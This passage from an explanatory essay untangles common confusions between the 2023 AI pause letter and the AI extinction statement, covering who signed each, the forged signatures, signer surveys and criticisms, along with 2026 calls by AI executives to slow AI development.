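News outlets covered executives' calls to slow AI together with fears of extinction. Three days before Amodei's essay, the researcher Jacob Coxon announced his resignation from Anthropic because he thought AI could cause human extinction. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #81*, treated the resignation and the executives' calls as one surge of public attention. *AISN* is the newsletter of CAIS, the organisation behind the extinction statement, so CAIS has now published a story about slowing AI. The Irish Times' *OpenAI boss and Elon Musk back calls* (2026) presented Altman and Musk together in its headline as supporters of slowing AI.

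| Text | Issued by | Request | Altman | Amodei | Musk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pause letter, March 2023 | FLI | Stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months | Forged, then removed | Did not sign | Signed |
| Extinction statement, May 2023 | CAIS | No specific action | Signed | Signed | Not listed |
| *Statement on Superintelligence*, 2025 | FLI | Prohibit superintelligence until there is scientific consensus and public support | Missing at launch | Missing at launch | Missing at launch |
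| *Pacing the Frontier*, July 2026 | Employees of AI companies | US support for developing the tools to pace AI | Did not sign | Signed | Not reported |
| *We Must Pace the Frontier*, September 2026 | Amodei | Slow the improvement of AI capabilities | Backed it | Wrote it | Backed it |

Someone who remembers Altman and Musk jointly calling for AI to slow down, amid fears of extinction, has a fairly accurate memory of September 2026. If they misdate it to 2023, they will wrongly think that Altman signed the pause letter and Musk signed the extinction statement. These are two of the errors that no report seems to have made so far.

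## Which arguments fail when the two are swapped

Someone who wrongly believes that Sam Altman signed the pause letter may accuse him of hypocrisy for it. After such a mistake is corrected, a similar accusation often still applies, and in Elon Musk's case the corrected accusation is worse. The first four arguments below are illustrations, since no one seems to have published them in exactly the mistaken form. The fifth is an easy assumption to make about the pause letter's signers, and two students tested it by asking some of them.

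### "Altman called for a pause in 2023 and kept building"

This argument assumes that Altman asked for a pause and that his company carried on regardless, but the first premise is false. At a U.S. Senate hearing on 16 May 2023, two weeks before the extinction statement, Senator Josh Hawley asked Altman whether he would pause development for six months or longer. According to the transcript, *Senate Hearing 118-037*, Altman replied that "the frame of the letter is wrong". He preferred audits and safety standards that a model would have to pass before training, and he asked what would happen when the six months ran out: "Do we pause for another six?"

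The second premise also needs qualifying. Altman testified that OpenAI had no plans to start training GPT-5 in the next six months, so for a while the company may have been doing roughly what the letter asked. But he also said it saw no reason not to train a new model.

Critics can still charge that AI executives signed a warning that required no sacrifice from them. Futurism correctly directed this charge at the extinction statement, mocking Altman for signing when he was "probably doing more than anyone else alive" to bring advanced AI into existence. Brian Merchant, a columnist at the Los Angeles Times, had argued in March that "apocalyptic doomsaying" served the marketing strategy of someone in Altman's position, and the paper repeated the line in its report on the extinction statement. It also quoted the tech writer Alex Kantrowitz, who speculated that the publicity might be linked to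 AI executives' calls for regulation. Facebook had previously asked for regulation and then had a say when politicians wrote the laws.

The charge that the warning was marketing makes much less sense against the pause letter. The heads of the leading labs didn't sign it, and a company would be unlikely to advertise by asking for a halt to its next product.

Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute (FLI), defended Altman, Demis Hassabis and Dario Amodei in an interview that AIPressRoom reposted. He thought they were very concerned but knew they "can't pause alone". A company that tried would fall behind, and its chief executive would be replaced by someone who didn't want to pause. Altman could add that he had asked the Senate for an agency with the power to grant and withdraw licences for the most capable models, which might well have hurt OpenAI. The cognitive scientist Gary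 Marcus, testifying beside him, supported an agency but warned that heavy rules can keep out small firms and leave the field to big ones.

Signing a statement that requires nothing of the signer is only weak evidence of sincerity, but it doesn't suggest insincerity. Marcus vouched for Altman's sincerity at the hearing. Two years later, in *Two Years Ago Today in AI History*, Marcus asked why the US government still had so much faith in Altman. Altman's later actions seem to have mattered more to Marcus than anything Altman signed. The warning may also have hurt the people who gave it in the long run. Capital Brief's *AI leaders can’t sell doom and expect applause* describes the founders of AI companies as baffled that the public believed them.

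### "The extinction warning was padded with fake names"

The known forged signatures were on the pause letter, not the extinction statement. The Center for AI Safety (CAIS) relied partly on weak email checks for the statement, which is a reason to look for forgeries but doesn't show that there were any.

The argument is partly right when applied to the pause letter, because FLI did display false signatures from famous people. But "padded" is unfair because it suggests that the organisers inflated their own list, whereas FLI blamed malicious outsiders and removed the names. FLI also had little need for fake signatures. Struckman and Kupiec (2023) report in *Why They're Worried* that FLI had personally approached hundreds of researchers and people in industry, and had their signatures weeks before it published the letter.

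Forged signatures would have hurt the extinction statement more than FLI's pause letter. The letter gives reasons for a pause, which readers can judge without knowing who signed it. The extinction statement gives no reasons, and CAIS published it largely to show how many experts were worried, so false names would have defeated most of its purpose.

### "Over 30,000 experts warned of extinction"

The claim that tens of thousands of experts have warned of extinction from AI combines the pause letter's signature count with the extinction statement's warning. The pause letter never uses the word "extinction", and the Future of Life Institute let members of the public sign it, so its total is not a count of experts.

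FLI's president, Tegmark (2023), told a Senate forum in *Written Statement of Dr. Max Tegmark* that "more than 30,000 experts, researchers, industry figures, and other leaders" had signed the pause letter. Further on, he described the extinction statement separately, saying it had a little over 350 signers. A hurried reader could still easily conclude that 30,000 experts had signed the extinction statement.

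Several hundred experts did rank extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. That smaller group better supports an argument from authority, because it includes three Turing Award winners (Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Martin Hellman) as well as Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, who wrote the standard AI textbook. A poll is better evidence of widespread public worry. The Center for AI Safety's press release cites one in which 61% of Americans thought AI threatened humanity's future.

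A defender of the 30,000 signers might reply that one of the letter's questions is about nonhuman minds that could "replace us", which is much the same as extinction. Tegmark probably sees it that way. Albergotti (2023), in *Author of ‘pause AI’ letter reflects on its impact*, quotes him saying that everyone goes extinct if anyone builds an out-of-control superintelligence. But Struckman and Kupiec found that a large majority of the signers they heard from did not envision the apocalyptic scenario in parts of the letter.

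### "Musk signed the extinction warning and then founded xAI"

Musk launched the AI company xAI in July 2023, after signing the pause letter. The charge that this was inconsistent is weaker if he is mistakenly said to have signed the extinction statement, because a person can consistently think that AI might kill everyone and start a company to build it more safely. Altman, Hassabis and Amodei were already running AI companies when they signed the extinction statement, which contained no request to stop.

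The pause letter did ask labs to stop, and it condemned the race between them. Musk joined that race about fifteen weeks after the letter. Fortune (2023) made this charge against him, noting that he had called for a six-month pause and launched xAI less than six months later. In May, the Los Angeles Times had already mentioned that he was reportedly backing a rival to ChatGPT called "TruthGPT".

Musk has a narrow defence, because the letter asked labs not to train anything more powerful than GPT-4, and founding a company is not training a model. xAI started with twelve people, including Musk, and was unlikely to overtake GPT-4 by September. No other lab had agreed to pause, either. Mollman (2023), in *Elon Musk ‘didn’t think anyone would actually agree’ to A.I. pause*, reports that Musk told a conference in France in June that he had never expected anyone to agree, but wanted to say "for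 the record" that they should. He said this before xAI launched, so he wasn't replying to this charge, and the remark makes it look as if signing committed him to little.

Musk could also point to his choice of adviser. When xAI launched, Fortune (2023) found on xAI's website that Dan Hendrycks, the director of CAIS, would advise the company. TIME describes his role as safety adviser. This gives people another reason to associate Musk with the extinction statement. Two of his xAI co-founders did sign it, so the mistaken sentence is nearly true of them.

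### "Those who signed the pause letter expected a pause"

Readers can mistake a demand for a forecast even without confusing the two texts. Signing the letter showed that someone was willing to ask publicly for a pause, but not whether they expected one to happen. Struckman and Kupiec asked some of the early signers whether they did in spring 2023, for a course at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT).

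Two students emailed the first hundred signers of the pause letter with public addresses, plus nearly every early signer connected with MIT, and invited them to an interview or to fill in a short form. They sent 143 emails, received 37 contributions, and spoke with 21 signers. Almost none had signed with much hope of a six-month pause, and nobody the students spoke to was strongly confident that it was realistic. Alessandro Perilli, a former technology executive, doubted that any signer had expected one. Moshe Vardi, a computer scientist at Rice University, "disagreed with almost every line" of the letter, and one anonymous signer hadn't read all of it.

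These signatories of the pause letter all agreed that AI development was moving too fast, and they wanted somebody to notice. Peter Reiner, who works on neuroscience ethics, thought the letter "gives some cover to companies for being cautious". Alan Winfield, a professor of robot ethics, wanted to get regulators' attention because he didn't believe a thousand signatures would make a difference. Joe Kwon, a researcher, would have been happy with more public attention to the risks even if the moratorium failed. Some did like the idea of a pause, which Reiner called "a particularly wise decision".

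Struckman and Kupiec admit to an "exceptionally small sample size and unabashed sampling bias". They heard only from signatories, which leaves out anyone who shared the letter's caution but rejected its solution. Their sample also leans towards MIT and people FLI had invited, so it is weak evidence about the thousands who signed later. Hindsight and pride may also have affected the answers, because no lab had agreed to pause by the time of the interviews and signatories could easily say they had never expected one to.

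Tegmark's account has the same weakness. He told Albergotti in September that he was "never expecting there to actually be an immediate pause" and had mainly wanted people to feel safe discussing whether to slow down. Yet the Future of Life Institute wrote in its FAQ, in the letter's first week, that its "central hope" was for the companies to pause and coordinate. The two accounts are compatible, since people can hope for things they don't expect, but the emphasis had certainly changed. Perhaps the best support for Tegmark comes from Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, who had nothing to gain by flattering him. In March, as Mollman recalls, Pichai guessed that the letter was meant as "a conversation starter".

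Marcus signed the pause letter but then declined to defend its main request. When Hawley described it at the U.S. Senate hearing as a moratorium on any further AI development, Marcus corrected him, saying that it covered only systems like GPT-5. Hawley then asked whether he wanted that moratorium. Marcus answered that he had taken the letter "spiritually, not literally". He wasn't sure that training GPT-5 needed to stop, but he thought nobody should release a system to 100 million people without outside review and a good case that it was safe.

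The signers asked for a pause, whatever they expected, so it is fair to hold them to the letter's words. A critic could also say that a signature from someone who rejects most of a letter shouldn't count for much. Benjamin Rosman, a computer scientist in South Africa, defended signing by telling Struckman and Kupiec that nobody agrees with everything in such a document and that he had weighed it up "on average".

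### A criticism that fits both texts

Emily Bender and other critics complain that such warnings distract from present harms, and this criticism applies to either text with little change. Bender co-wrote a reply to the pause letter, and the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR) published that reply. Popular Science reports that DAIR circulated it again when the extinction statement came out. The reply calls for regulation focused on transparency, accountability and preventing exploitative labour practices, and these demands don't depend on which warning prompted them. Meyer likewise thought that the one-sentence statement repeated one of the most criticised features of the pause letter.

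The fit isn't perfect, because FLI's letter mentions propaganda and lost jobs, while the extinction statement mentions no present harm. Many of the signers who spoke to Struckman and Kupiec also shared Bender's concerns. Vardi told them that "Doomsday is not upon us", and Winfield was angry about the treatment of the low-paid workers who moderate online content.

Both organisations replied that people can work on present and future harms together. In its FAQ, the Future of Life Institute called them "not mutually exclusive" and listed its support for the European Union's AI Act and other measures against discrimination and misinformation. It answered the charge that it was feeding hype by saying that it might be wrong about how soon very powerful AI would arrive, but that the consequences would be profound if it was right. Popular Science quotes Hendrycks as saying that it would be reckless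 either to prioritise only present harms or to ignore them. DAIR's Dylan Baker was unpersuaded and called the extinction statement "self-serving hype disguised as raising the alarm".

These replies show that FLI and CAIS cared about present harms, but a text can distract people even if its publisher means well. The U.S. Senate hearing is weak evidence that the pause letter had not distracted senators. Seven weeks after FLI published the letter, the senators asked mostly about jobs, privacy, copyright and elections. Altman remarked that current risks had taken up most of the time, and Marcus said that they had "hardly talked at all about long-term risk". But the hearing came two weeks before the extinction statement, so a defender of CAIS can't cite it as evidence.
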